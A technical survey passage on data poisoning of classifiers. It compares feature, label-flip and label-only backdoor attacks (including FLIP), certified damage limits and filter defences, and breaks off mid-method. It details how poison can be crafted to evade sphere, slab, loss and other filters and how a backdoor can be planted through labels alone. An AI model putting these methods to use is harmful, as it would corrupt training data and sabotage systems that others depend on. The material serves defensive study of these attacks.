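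Lu and colleagues' attack trains a second neural network that turns ordinary training images into poisoned ones. The attack alternates between updating this network once and training the victim's model for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned data. Each update of the attacker's network uses the formula $-H^{-1}M$ at the victim model's current parameters, with conjugate gradients to avoid computing the inverse. Because the attacker's network produces all the poisoned images together, the running time doesn't depend on how many there are. At the end, Lu and colleagues train a model from scratch on the combined data to measure the damage.

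The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data (η = 2.9%). MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 is a network with 18 layers.

| Data and model | Accuracy without attack | Label flips | Back-gradient | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
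| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | not tested | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not tested | 5.54 |

The damage to neural networks is small in absolute terms. On MNIST, the strongest attack lowered their accuracy by at most 1.5 points, about half the percentage of data that was poisoned. The effect is larger relative to the original error, as ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 10.6%. The attack was also slow, taking 75 hours for the convolutional network on MNIST. Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

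The label flips in this table followed a fixed rule that pairs each digit with another, so a label-only attacker who searched for the most harmful flips might have done more damage. Lu and colleagues' attack was also limited, because it altered only the images' features and kept their correct labels. An attacker who could choose the labels as well might do more damage.

Lu and colleagues also explain why earlier attacks had looked stronger. With the poison fixed at 3%, both the SVM attack and back-gradient optimisation became less effective as the training set grew. Muñoz-González and colleagues had almost doubled the error of logistic regression trained on 1,000 images with about 6% poison. The same method raised the error by only a third on the full MNIST data with 3% poison.

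### Which models can an attacker reach?

The bilevel problem becomes much easier if the attacker first chooses the parameters $\theta^*$ that the learner should end up with. The attacker then only has to find poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at $\theta^*$, which it can do without retraining the model. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a follow-up to Lu and colleagues' work, studies which targets are possible. It concludes that, under mild conditions, a threshold largely determines how much poison a given target requires. An attacker with less poison than the threshold can't reach the target, whatever points it submits. The threshold can be computed without any training.

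Logistic regression without a regulariser shows how such a threshold arises. Let $g$ be the average gradient of the clean examples at $\theta^*$, and let $\rho$ be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The gradients cancel if the average gradient of the poisoned points is $-g/\rho$. Using the gradient formula from the previous section and taking the product with $\theta^*$ on both sides gives, for copies of a single poisoned point,

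$$z\,\sigma(-z) = \frac{\theta^*\!\cdot g}{\rho} \quad\text{with}\quad z = y\,\theta^*\!\cdot x$$

The left-hand side can never exceed 0.278, its value at $z = 1.278$. Mixing different points doesn't help, because their average can't exceed this maximum either. The attacker therefore needs

$$\rho \;\geq\; \frac{\theta^*\!\cdot g}{0.278}$$

If the features are unrestricted, this amount is also enough, and the attacker can use copies of one point. The product $\theta^*\!\cdot g$ is large when the clean data strongly contradict the target and the target is very confident in its predictions.

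Suppose all clean examples have $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and a label equal to $x$. Any model with a negative parameter gets every one of them wrong, but the required amount of poison varies enormously:

| Target parameter | Poison needed, relative to clean data | Distance of the poisoned points from zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 19% | 13 |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | 128 |

An attacker who only wants wrong answers should choose a target that is wrong but barely confident. The poisoned points must then lie far outside the normal range. An attacker who had to keep $x$ at 1 or −1 would need at least as many poisoned points as clean ones to make the parameter negative.

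The 2023 paper combines this approach with an attack called Gradient Canceling (GC), which searches for points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data. With carefully chosen targets, GC did more damage than earlier indiscriminate attacks. But the paper still describes the effect of existing attacks as underwhelming when the attacker can add only a small fraction of corrupted data. Canceling the gradients also guarantees less for neural networks, because training could stop at the target, but a model trained from a different starting point may never reach it.

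### Searching over labels instead

An attacker who can change only class labels has no gradient to follow and must instead choose which existing examples to relabel. There are about $2\times10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 examples out of 1,000. Mei and Zhu's framework doesn't cover this case, which they left to future work.

The derivative from the optimality conditions is still useful for ranking the candidates. In logistic regression, flipping the label of an example changes its gradient by exactly $y_i x_i$. The resulting change in the validation loss is therefore approximately

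$$-\,y_i\, x_i\cdot v \quad\text{with}\quad v = H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(V,\hat\theta)$$

The attacker computes $v$ once and can then score every example with a single multiplication. The scores become unreliable after many flips, because each flip changes the model and therefore the effect of the next flip. A simple remedy is a greedy search, in which the attacker makes the best available change, updates the model and repeats.

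Greedy searches sometimes come with a guarantee. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that a family of NP-hard attack problems amounts to maximising a submodular function. Such functions have diminishing returns, so a change adds less when the attacker has already made others. If extra changes also never reduce the value, a classic theorem guarantees that choosing a fixed number of changes greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

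A label-only search is therefore not necessarily slower than a search over features, but if the best flip does little damage, the attacker can't refine it. Published attacks on features generally avoid the discrete part of the problem. Both the SVM attack and back-gradient optimisation fix the poisoned label at the start and then optimise only the features. Mixed-integer programming, which the 2026 paper on exact certification uses, can handle labels and features together because it allows yes-or-no decisions and continuous quantities in the same problem.

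The difficulty disappears when the labels are numbers, as in regression. Mei and Zhu demonstrated this with records of how many days a lake in Wisconsin was frozen each winter from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to these records fell by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by changing only the recorded numbers of days. The optimal attack has an exact formula, which depends on how the attacker measures the total change. An attacker who minimizes the sum of the squared changes adjusts almost every winter, but none by more than about 5 days. One who minimizes the sum of the absolute changes alters only the last winter, by about 170 days.

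## How is the worst possible damage bounded when the defender filters the data?

Attacks found by computation give only a lower limit on the worst possible damage, because a better search might find a more damaging attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated an approximate upper limit that covers every possible attack on certain defenders. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method, and adds poisoned points to the $n$ clean ones. The defender discards every point outside a feasible set $F$ and trains a model on the rest using a convex loss. As before, ρ is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, so ρ = 3% corresponds to η = 2.9% and ρ = 30% to η = 23%.

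A defender who accepts any feature values can't usefully limit the damage, because the hinge loss of a support vector machine, $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^\top x)$, can grow without bound. Restricting the labels to 1 and −1 doesn't prevent this, so the defender has to restrict the features.

### Sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two filters that compare each point with the centre of its class, $\mu_y$, which is the average of the inputs with label $y$. The sphere filter keeps a point only if it lies close enough to that centre:

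$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y$$

The slab filter measures the distance only along the line that joins the two class centres:

$$\big|(x-\mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big| \le s_y$$

The defender chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$, for example so that 70% of the clean data pass. The two filters catch different points. Because images have hundreds of pixels, a 7 labelled as a 1 may be no further from the centre of the 1s than some untidy 1s are, and so pass the sphere filter. The slab filter, which measures distance along the line between the two class centres, catches this image because it is far from the centre of the 1s in that direction. A point that is far from the centre in a direction unrelated to that line passes the slab filter but fails the sphere filter.

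Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an "oracle" defender who knows the true centres. Real defenders have to estimate the centres, so an attack that succeeds even against the oracle will probably succeed against them too.

### Deriving the limit

Let $\hat\theta$ be the model that the defender ends up with, and let $\bar L(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model θ on the clean training data. The derivation takes four steps:

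1. If the model doesn't overfit, its test loss is close to $\bar L(\hat\theta)$.
2. A loss is never negative, so adding the losses on the poisoned points can only increase the total:
$$\bar L(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \bar L(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{poison}}\ell(\hat\theta; x, y)$$
3. Training chose $\hat\theta$ to minimise the right-hand side, so any other model θ would make it at least as large.
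4. For any such θ, each of the $\rho n$ poisoned points has at most the largest loss that a point in $F$ can have.

Together these steps give

$$\text{test loss} \;\lesssim\; \min_\theta\Big[\,\bar L(\theta) + \rho \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta; x, y)\Big]$$

The formula depends only on the clean data, the amount of poison and the feasible set, not on the specific attack. If $U(\theta)$ denotes the expression in brackets, then $U(\theta)$ is a valid limit on the loss for every $\theta$, and minimising over $\theta$ gives the tightest of these limits. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so a limit on the loss is also a limit on the error rate.

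The sign ≲ reflects two approximations. Step 1 assumes that training and test loss are equal on clean data. If the defender caps the length of θ, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Step 3 assumes that the defender trains on all the clean data, although the filter removes some of it. The resulting error is small as long as the removed points have little influence on the model.

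A small example shows how the limit depends on the features. Suppose all clean inputs are 1 or −1 with a label equal to $x$, the model has one parameter θ, and the filter accepts any $x$ between $-R$ and $R$. For θ between 0 and 1, the clean loss is 1 − θ. The worst feasible point is $x = R$ with the label −1, or its mirror image, and has a loss of 1 + θ$R$. So

$$U(\theta) = 1-\theta+\rho\,(1+\theta R)$$

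If ρ$R$ is below 1, the minimum is at θ = 1 and equals ρ(1 + $R$). Otherwise it is at θ = 0 and equals 1 + ρ. For ρ = 3%, this gives:

| Largest $x$ that the filter accepts | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.93 |
| 100, or no filter | 1.03 |

The last row is worthless, since a model that ignores the input already has a loss of 1.

The limit can also overstate the damage. In this example, an attacker restricted to points below 33 does no damage, because training still ends at θ = 1, which classifies every clean example correctly. The whole loss of 0.33 in the second row comes from the poisoned points, and step 2 counts that loss as damage. Once the attacker can use points beyond 33, they can reverse the classifier so that it is wrong on every clean example.

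### An attack that nearly reaches the limit

Steinhardt and colleagues compute the limit with an algorithm that also produces an attack:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, and record it.
2. Move the model a small step in the direction that reduces its clean loss plus ρ times its loss on that point.
3. Repeat until there are $\rho n$ recorded points.

The lowest value of $U$ reached during the procedure, $U^*$, is the upper limit on the damage. The recorded points form an attack of exactly the permitted size. For a linear classifier with these filters, the first step is to solve one quadratic program per label, which standard software can do.

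To see why the attack comes close to the limit, consider the loss in each round, which is the clean loss plus ρ times the loss on the recorded point. Since that point was the worst one for the current model, the loss in the round equals $U$ at that model and is at least $U^*$. Now take one fixed model and average its loss over all the rounds. The result is its total training loss on the clean data and the whole attack, divided by $n$. The best fixed model is therefore the one that the defender would learn from the attacked data. Online learning theory calls the difference between the loss that the algorithm accumulated and that of the best fixed model its regret, so

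$$U^* - \big(\text{training loss under the attack}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\text{regret}}{\rho n}$$

For suitable algorithms, the average regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the guaranteed gap with 3,900 poisoned points is a tenth of the gap with 39.

In optimisation terms, this is a duality result. The attacker maximises over datasets while the defender minimises over models, and with convex losses and many points, the order in which they choose hardly matters. But the result concerns the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. The attack raises the test loss by a similar amount only if the model fits the poisoned points well. In the small example, it didn't fit them well when $x$ was below 33.

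### What each attacker can add

Only the feasible set in the formula depends on whether the attacker controls features. An attacker who can add examples but can't write new features has to reuse existing inputs with either label. These examples are a small part of $F$, so for any θ the largest loss among them can't exceed the largest loss in $F$, and the minimum over θ can't be higher either. In the small example, the existing inputs are 1 and −1, and the label-only attacker's limit is 0.06 however large $R$ is. With $R = 10$, an attacker who also controls features has a limit more than five times as high.

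The gap can be much wider in high dimensions. Suppose a model has a parameter vector of length 1, and the data are 10,000 examples from a standard Gaussian distribution with 10,000 features. An attacker who can only flip labels gets the highest loss by flipping the example that the model classifies most confidently. That example lies about four units from the boundary, so its loss after the flip is about 5. If the filter accepts any input of normal length, which is about 100, an attacker who can also choose the features can place a new point 100 units from the boundary, with a loss of 101.

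The slab filter restricts the label-only attacker even more when the classes are well separated. A flipped example then lies near the centre of its original class and far from the centre of its new one, so the filter discards it. An attacker who also controls features can move the point towards the new class's centre until it just passes the filter.

The comparison applies to added examples. If the attacker relabels examples that are already in the training set, step 2 fails, because the training loss no longer includes all the clean examples with their correct labels.

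### Resistant images and vulnerable reviews

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the method on linear support vector machines with two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish contains 1,800 images of dogs and fish. An existing neural network computed 2,048 features from each Dogfish image. Against the oracle filters, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset, even with ρ = 30%. The certified limits they report are 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Except when there was little poison, the model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so the clean loss came close to the limit. Most of the poison gathered around a single point at the edge of the feasible set.

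The IMDB film review dataset was much more vulnerable. It has 25,000 training reviews and 89,527 features, one for each distinct word. Adding 750 reviews (ρ = 3%) raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the oracle filters. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart.

Attacks on text also fall further short of the damage limit, because word counts must be whole numbers. Allowing fractions enlarges the set of points the attacker can choose from, so the limit stays valid, but the attacker then has to round the counts, which makes the attack less effective. Steinhardt and colleagues found a fairly large gap between the attack's damage and the limit on both IMDB and Enron, a spam detection dataset with 4,137 training emails.

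Computing the limit requires clean data, which someone under attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. The limit also doesn't extend to neural networks, because step 3 requires training to find the lowest possible loss and their losses aren't convex.

### When the poison moves the filter

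A real defender must estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. Suppose each class makes up half of the clean data and the attacker puts all the poison in one class. At ρ = 30%, the poison makes up 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of that class and moves its centre 37.5% of the way towards the poisoned points. At ρ = 3%, it moves the centre only 5.7% of the way.

Moving one centre also rotates the line between the two centres, and the slab rotates with it. Poisoned points far outside the original feasible set can then pass the filter. With ρ = 30%, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7, well above the 7% certified for the oracle, and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. They could still certify that both datasets were resilient when ρ was 5% or less.

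This attack is harder to compute because each poisoned point affects which others pass the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that, for two classes, four distinct points are enough in each round of the search. Given the share of poison at each point, the problem depends only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four points, the two clean centres and the model. It therefore reduces to finding the 7 × 7 matrix of these products, regardless of how many features the data have. However, the attack is no longer guaranteed to come close to the limit, because a mixture of two attacks that pass the filter may fail it.

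A defender with a trusted clean sample can estimate the centres from that instead. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) takes this approach for models that update after every new example. Of the three filters it tests, the slab filter was potentially the strongest. It could prevent attackers from reaching their target model while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. A filter that only capped the length of each input was the weakest.

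### Attacks that pass five filters

In their 2018 paper, Koh and colleagues asked whether an attacker could defeat many filters with a single set of poison. They limited the attacker to ρ = 3% and used five filters, each of which learned its settings from the poisoned data and discarded 5% of every class:

- The sphere filter removes points far from their class centre.
- The slab filter does the same along the line between the centres.
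- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points that it fits worst.
- The singular-value filter finds a few directions that account for most of the data and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

They ran each filter separately against the same poison and judged an attack by its weakest result.

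Koh and colleagues used clustered points to pass the last three filters. If many poisoned points lie close together, each has near neighbours, even if the group is far from the clean data. A cluster can also pull one of the main directions of the data towards itself. The loss filter's model is also more likely to fit clustered points, since fitting one means fitting them all. Their two-point theorem guarantees that clustering doesn't weaken the attack as long as the feasible set stays fixed. An attacker can add a little random noise to the points so that a defender can't remove them as exact duplicates.

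The sphere and slab filters depend on class centres, which a small cluster of poisoned points can't move far. Koh and colleagues therefore built these two filters into the optimisation as constraints, and combined the constraints with clustering in three attacks.

The influence attack uses gradient ascent with the Hessian formula and, after each step, moves to the nearest point that passes the filters. On Enron, it raised the test error from 3% to 13% with ρ = 1% and to 21% with ρ = 3%. On Dogfish, it raised the error from 1% to 8% with ρ = 3%, while the error on MNIST-1-7 hardly changed. The attack was too slow for IMDB.

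Like Gradient Canceling, the KKT attack starts with a target model for the defender to learn, which Koh and colleagues call the decoy parameters. A good decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data, because otherwise training would produce a different model. To find one, they took test examples that the clean model fitted poorly, flipped their labels, added several copies to the clean data and trained on the result. The flipped labels are easy to fit because the clean model already tended to predict them. For Enron, they generated 99 candidates and kept 48.

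With a fixed decoy, the attacker looks for two points, one per class, that cancel the clean data's gradient at the decoy. For a support vector machine, this is a convex problem once the attacker decides how to divide the poison between the classes, so Koh and colleagues tried seven divisions. The decoy also helps the attacker evade the loss filter. That filter depends on a model that the attack changes, but a successful attack produces a model close to the decoy, so the attacker can require every poisoned point to have a low loss on the decoy.

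The min-max attack builds on Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm, which repeatedly chooses the points with the highest loss. At small ρ, the model may never fit these points, so the loss filter easily detects them. The original method reached an error of only 10.0% on Enron, even with improved rounding. Koh and colleagues instead searched for points with high loss under the current model and low loss under the decoy, which raised the error to 23.7%.

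| Attack at ρ = 3% | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3% | 12% | |
| influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

For this comparison, Koh and colleagues computed the filter constraints once, from the clean data. The influence attack reached 21% when they instead updated the constraints during the search.

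Part of the gain came from accounting for rounding. If a word count of 0.01 is rounded to 1 with a probability of 1% and to 0 otherwise, its average stays the same but its average square rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Over thousands of words, this can push an email outside the sphere, so Koh and colleagues included the expected increase in their constraints. This added a few percentage points to the error the influence attack caused on Enron.

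The five filters differed greatly in how much they helped. Without the sphere filter, the attacker could move points arbitrarily far away. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did so on Enron. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters added almost nothing. More regularisation limits the influence of any single point, but it often increased the error. A heavily regularised model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned points well, so it gives up accuracy on the clean ones.

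These results apply to automatic filters. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a person might still notice a poisoned email, since its word counts might not match any grammatical sentence.

### Checking the points together

Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would be enough. Even with a perfect model of the clean distribution, a defender who judges points one at a time can accept many plausible points that together shift an average a long way. This happened in the Gaussian example with 10,000 features, where every poisoned point had a normal length.

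Robust estimation instead tests for the combined effect of the poisoned examples. In 2018, Ilias Diakonikolas, Jacob Steinhardt and four colleagues applied this idea to general learners in an algorithm called Sever. Sever works like the variance check for halfspaces, but it examines each example's gradient at the trained parameters rather than its input, and it retrains the model after each round of removals.

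Sever looks only at gradients, so it can ignore features that are strange but harmless. Clustering the poison defeats the nearest-neighbour filter but makes the poison easier for Sever to find, because its gradients all point the same way. Suppose the clean gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poison makes up 3% of all examples and has a gradient of 10 in one direction. The poison shifts the average gradient by 0.3 and raises the variance in that direction to about 4, which is easy to detect. If the poison has a gradient of 3 instead, the shift falls to 0.09 and the variance to about 1.2, which is much harder to tell from clean data.

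Sever therefore limits the damage less well when clean gradients naturally vary a lot, because poisoned points are harder to detect among them. Koh and colleagues called the first results promising but wanted to see Sever attacked directly, as they had attacked the simpler filters. Wang and colleagues point out that Sever also needs the whole dataset at the start, so it doesn't suit a model that learns from a continuous stream. Klivans and colleagues' 2025 polynomial filters extend the same principle beyond variance.

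### Which datasets resist without a filter?

Poisoning does little damage on some datasets even without a defense. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four attacks, including the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, against undefended linear models. The application set the only limits on the features, such as the valid range of a pixel. With ρ = 3%, the best attack raised the test error of a support vector machine by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7 and on the digit pair 6–9, by about 9 points on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron.

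On most datasets, the four attacks performed similarly. The datasets that resisted them might be safe, or all four attacks might share a weakness. To find out, Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack on data with one feature and a Gaussian distribution for each class, and derived upper limits on the damage for general distributions. They found that a dataset resists poisoning when its classes are far apart, the points within each class vary little, and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. For data with many features, they measured these three properties after projecting the points onto a single direction.

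The example with inputs at 1 and −1 shows how two of these factors interact. If the classes are at $m$ and $-m$ instead, the attack succeeds only when ρ$R$ is greater than $m$. With ρ = 3%, the attacker must place points more than 33 times as far out as the classes. Pixel limits make this impossible for well-separated digits. When a class is spread out, some of its points lie near the boundary, and a much smaller shift can misclassify them.

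Low error on clean data is not a reliable sign of safety. Suya and colleagues made the Enron emails easier to classify by removing the 3% closest to the decision boundary, but attacks still raised the error by more than 30 percentage points. Adult, another standard dataset, has a higher initial error than the MNIST digits and resisted all the attacks. This comparison uses the absolute increase in error, and Suya and colleagues note that the relative increase may matter more in security applications. On MNIST-1-7, where the initial error is about 1%, a rise of three points would quadruple the number of mistakes.

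Wang and colleagues constructed an extreme example of how the number of features affects the damage. A model learns from a stream of examples and rejects any input vector longer than 1, and the attacker may insert one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. If the only inputs are 1 and −1, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In another version, inputs have 10,000 features, and each clean input has a single nonzero feature, which is 1 or −1 and determines the label. With probability above 99%, the attacker can then cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

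Each clean example affects the parameter for only one feature. A poisoned input can have all 10,000 features nonzero, each with magnitude 0.01, and still have a length of 1. At the start of training, a clean example pushes its one parameter by 0.5 in the right direction, an average of 0.00005 across all parameters. A poisoned example pushes every parameter by 0.005 in the wrong direction. Clean examples are ten times as common, but the poison's total push on the average parameter is still ten times as strong.

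### When someone else assigns the labels

A defender can also prevent the attacker from choosing the labels. Wang and colleagues analysed this defence under the name "labelling oracle". The attacker submits inputs of length at most $R$, and a person or program $g$ labels them, so the feasible set contains only points of the form $(x, g(x))$. The attacker tries to make an online logistic regression reach a target model $\theta^*$.

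Each example pushes a logistic regression in the direction $y\,x$, so the model always moves from its starting point $\theta_0$ by a sum of positive multiples of such vectors. Let $Z$ be the set of vectors $y\,x$ that the oracle allows. Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If $Z$ contains a short line from the origin in the direction from the clean model to $\theta^*$, the attacker can head straight for the target. The number of poisoned examples grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.
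- If $Z$ lies inside a convex set that contains no point in the direction from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$, no amount of poison can produce the target. Any sum of positive multiples of vectors in a convex set points towards some member of that set.
- In the remaining cases, the attack can be anything from fast to impossible, depending on the shape of $Z$.

Suppose an oracle always applies the true rule, a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin perpendicular to $w$. Every correctly labelled example has a positive product $w\cdot(y\,x)$, so every push has a positive component along $w$, and an attacker starting from $\theta_0 = 0$ can never produce the reversed classifier $-w$. But an input close to the true boundary has a tiny component along $w$ and can have a large one in another direction $u$. By submitting such inputs, all correctly labelled, the attacker can tilt the boundary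 by almost 90 degrees. If the clean inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a tilt of 80 degrees gives a test error of 44%.

An oracle therefore rules out some target models but may not keep the error low. It protects better if the defender also rejects unusual inputs near the boundary, which leaves the attacker fewer directions to push in. Wang and colleagues tested their other filters on four real datasets but analysed the oracle only in theory, because they had no suitable labelling function for those tasks.

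## What do experiments show when labels, features or both are altered?

The most direct comparison is in an appendix to Koh and colleagues' 2018 paper on defeating five filters. They ran a label-flip attack on the Enron spam dataset with the same budget as their other attacks, ρ = 3%, or about 124 emails added to 4,137 clean ones. The label-flip attack raised test error by 2 percentage points, while the attacks that also chose the features raised it by 15 to 20 points.

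The flipping method was a variant of alfa, which Xiao and two colleagues published in 2012. It selects examples whose flipped label has a high loss under the clean model and a low loss under the poisoned one. Suppose the clean support vector machine gives a spam email a score of 2. If the email is relabelled as legitimate, its hinge loss is 1 + 2 = 3. If the poisoned model would score it at −0.5, the loss on the flipped label falls to 0.5, so the email contributes 2.5 to the attack's objective. The method therefore favours emails that the clean model classifies confidently but that the attack can cause the poisoned model to misclassify.

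The comparison favoured the label attacker. It could take its emails from the test set, so a model that fitted a flipped email would get a test email wrong, and it could use the same email more than once. It also faced only the sphere filter, while the other attacks faced harder defences. Even so, each percentage point of poison added only about 0.7 points of error, compared with 5 to 7 for the attackers who wrote their own emails.

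Koh and colleagues conclude that changing only the labels gives an attacker little power relative to changing the features as well, but their evidence is limited to one dataset, one linear model and one way of choosing the flips. They also say the result is for their own implementation, and a better search might have found more harmful flips. The dataset, Enron, is a favourable case for feature control. On the digits in MNIST-1-7, their influence attack hardly changed the error, so a gap of 15 points couldn't have appeared there. The label attacker also added flipped emails instead of relabelling existing ones, so all the clean emails stayed in the training set and counteracted them.

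The KKT attack, one of the stronger ones, used copies of label-flipped test emails to find its target model. Label flips can therefore produce very damaging models if the attacker is allowed to add enough of them. Controlling the features let the attacker approximate such a model with far less poison, and on this evidence that reduction accounted for much of the benefit of feature control on Enron.

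An older result is consistent with this. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov needed to flip about 40% of the labels at random to do serious damage, or about 30% if they chose which ones. With two classes, flipping 50% at random erases all the information in the labels, so 40% is close to the limit. A year later, the same three researchers raised the error on pairs of digits to between 15% and 20% with a single crafted image among about 100. The two papers aren't a controlled comparison, but differences in set-up alone are unlikely to explain why label flipping had to corrupt at least 30 times as large a share of the training data.

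Lu and colleagues also found that altering features was more effective against neural networks than flipping labels, but they compared an optimised feature attack with label flips that followed a fixed rule.

### Choosing new flips at every step

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi choose the label flips more carefully. They criticize earlier label-only attacks for typically assuming control over at least 85% of the labels or access to the validation set, and for having to train many classifiers to choose the flips. Their method needs no extra training. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient that the honest data would produce and relabels examples so that the actual gradient agrees with it as little as possible.

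For softmax regression this has an exact solution. Let $\Delta_c$ be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $c$. An honest training step would lower the score of class $c$ on an image $x$ in proportion to $\Delta_c\cdot x$. The attacker gains most by giving the image the label whose score the honest step would lower most. Relative to keeping the correct label $y$, the gain is

$$\Gamma = \max_c\,(\Delta_c\cdot x) - \Delta_y\cdot x$$

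Suppose the products for one image are −0.3 for the correct label and 0.05 and 0.2 for two wrong ones. The attacker picks the label with 0.2, a gain of 0.5 over the correct label. It finds the best wrong label for every image it controls in the same way, then flips the labels with the largest gains until the budget runs out. Because the gains add up, no other set of flips does better at that step. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi don't claim that the sequence of flips is the best over a whole training run.

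The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the 2025 version of the paper, flipping 5% of the labels lowered the test accuracy of ten-class models by 10% to 19%, averaged over six runs and the last 20 of 200 passes through the data. One variant of the attack only opposed the honest gradient. Another steered training towards a chosen target model, such as one that reads every digit as the next one up, and its results varied less from run to run. The 2025 version also claimed that flipping at most 0.1% of the labels could sabotage a model. The 2026 revision puts the figure for serious damage at 5% and adds experiments on a small two-layer neural network, which the attack also degraded.

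The 5% budget applies to each round, which is different from poisoning 5% of a stored dataset. In the 2025 experiments, the attacker received a new random subset in each pass and flipped labels in it, and the correct labels were then restored. An attacker with access to 5% of the images in each of 200 passes would reach all but about two of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and would have access to each image in about ten passes on average. The attacker also saw the current model before every choice. A malicious participant in federated learning might have such access, but an annotator who submits labels once, before training starts, does not.

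Preprocessing affects how much more harm optimised label flips do than random ones. If the images all have the same length, this gain depends mainly on their direction. If their lengths differ, the longest images dominate the ranking, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that optimised flips may then do little more harm than random ones in some settings.

The 2026 version also replaces the plain average of the participants' gradients with two rules that resist extreme values. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi had derived their label flips for plain averaging, yet the damage under both rules approached that of Little Is Enough, a well-known attack that sends gradients directly. That attack shifts the average honest gradient by an amount chosen so that the server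 doesn't recognise it as an outlier. Flipped labels may come so close to matching it because the server discards extreme gradients, so even an attacker who can send any gradient has to stay close to the honest ones.

The nearest counterpart with control of both features and labels is the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, which broke the training of neural networks in three out of four runs with 1% poisoned images in each batch. Both attackers see the model at every step, but the one that controlled both features and labels had a fifth of the other's budget. It also knew less about the data, since it couldn't see the batch it was poisoning and worked from a separate sample of similar images. It still did more harm in those runs, but the models and training settings differ, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

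Both papers also show how much repeated access helps an attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues argue that data poisoning had looked weak against neural networks partly because studies let the attacker submit poison only once, while attackers who sent gradients could respond to every update. Lu and colleagues' result fits this account, since they had three times the budget but chose the poison before the final training run, and ResNet-18 kept 89% accuracy. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Bouaziz and colleagues call their result a worst-case attack.

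### A backdoor made only of labels

Jha, Hayase and Oh showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels, without putting the trigger into any training image. They changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, or 2%. Models trained on the altered data gave the attacker's answer on 99.4% of the test images with the trigger, while their accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

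A rough calculation for a linear model suggests how this is possible. Suppose the trigger shifts an image by 10 units along some direction in the space of images, and ordinary images vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. If this variation is Gaussian, the 2% of images furthest along the direction average 2.4 units from the mean. If the attacker relabels these as "deer", the model learns to treat that direction as evidence of a deer, even though no training image contains the trigger. A conventional poisoned image is shifted by the full 10 units, so the label-only attacker needs about four times as many examples to have the same effect.

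Jha and colleagues tried a version of this idea as a baseline, flipping the labels of images that have the largest inner product with the trigger. It worked less well than their main method, called FLIP, which chooses its flips in three steps:

1. The attacker trains an "expert" model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. It saves the parameters at many points during training. The victim never receives this model or its images.
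2. The attacker looks for labels that would make a model trained on clean images follow the same path. Starting from saved parameters $\theta_k$, it compares the expert's next parameters $\theta_{k+1}$ with the parameters $\phi_{k+1}$ that one step on clean images with the new labels would produce. It then adjusts the labels to reduce
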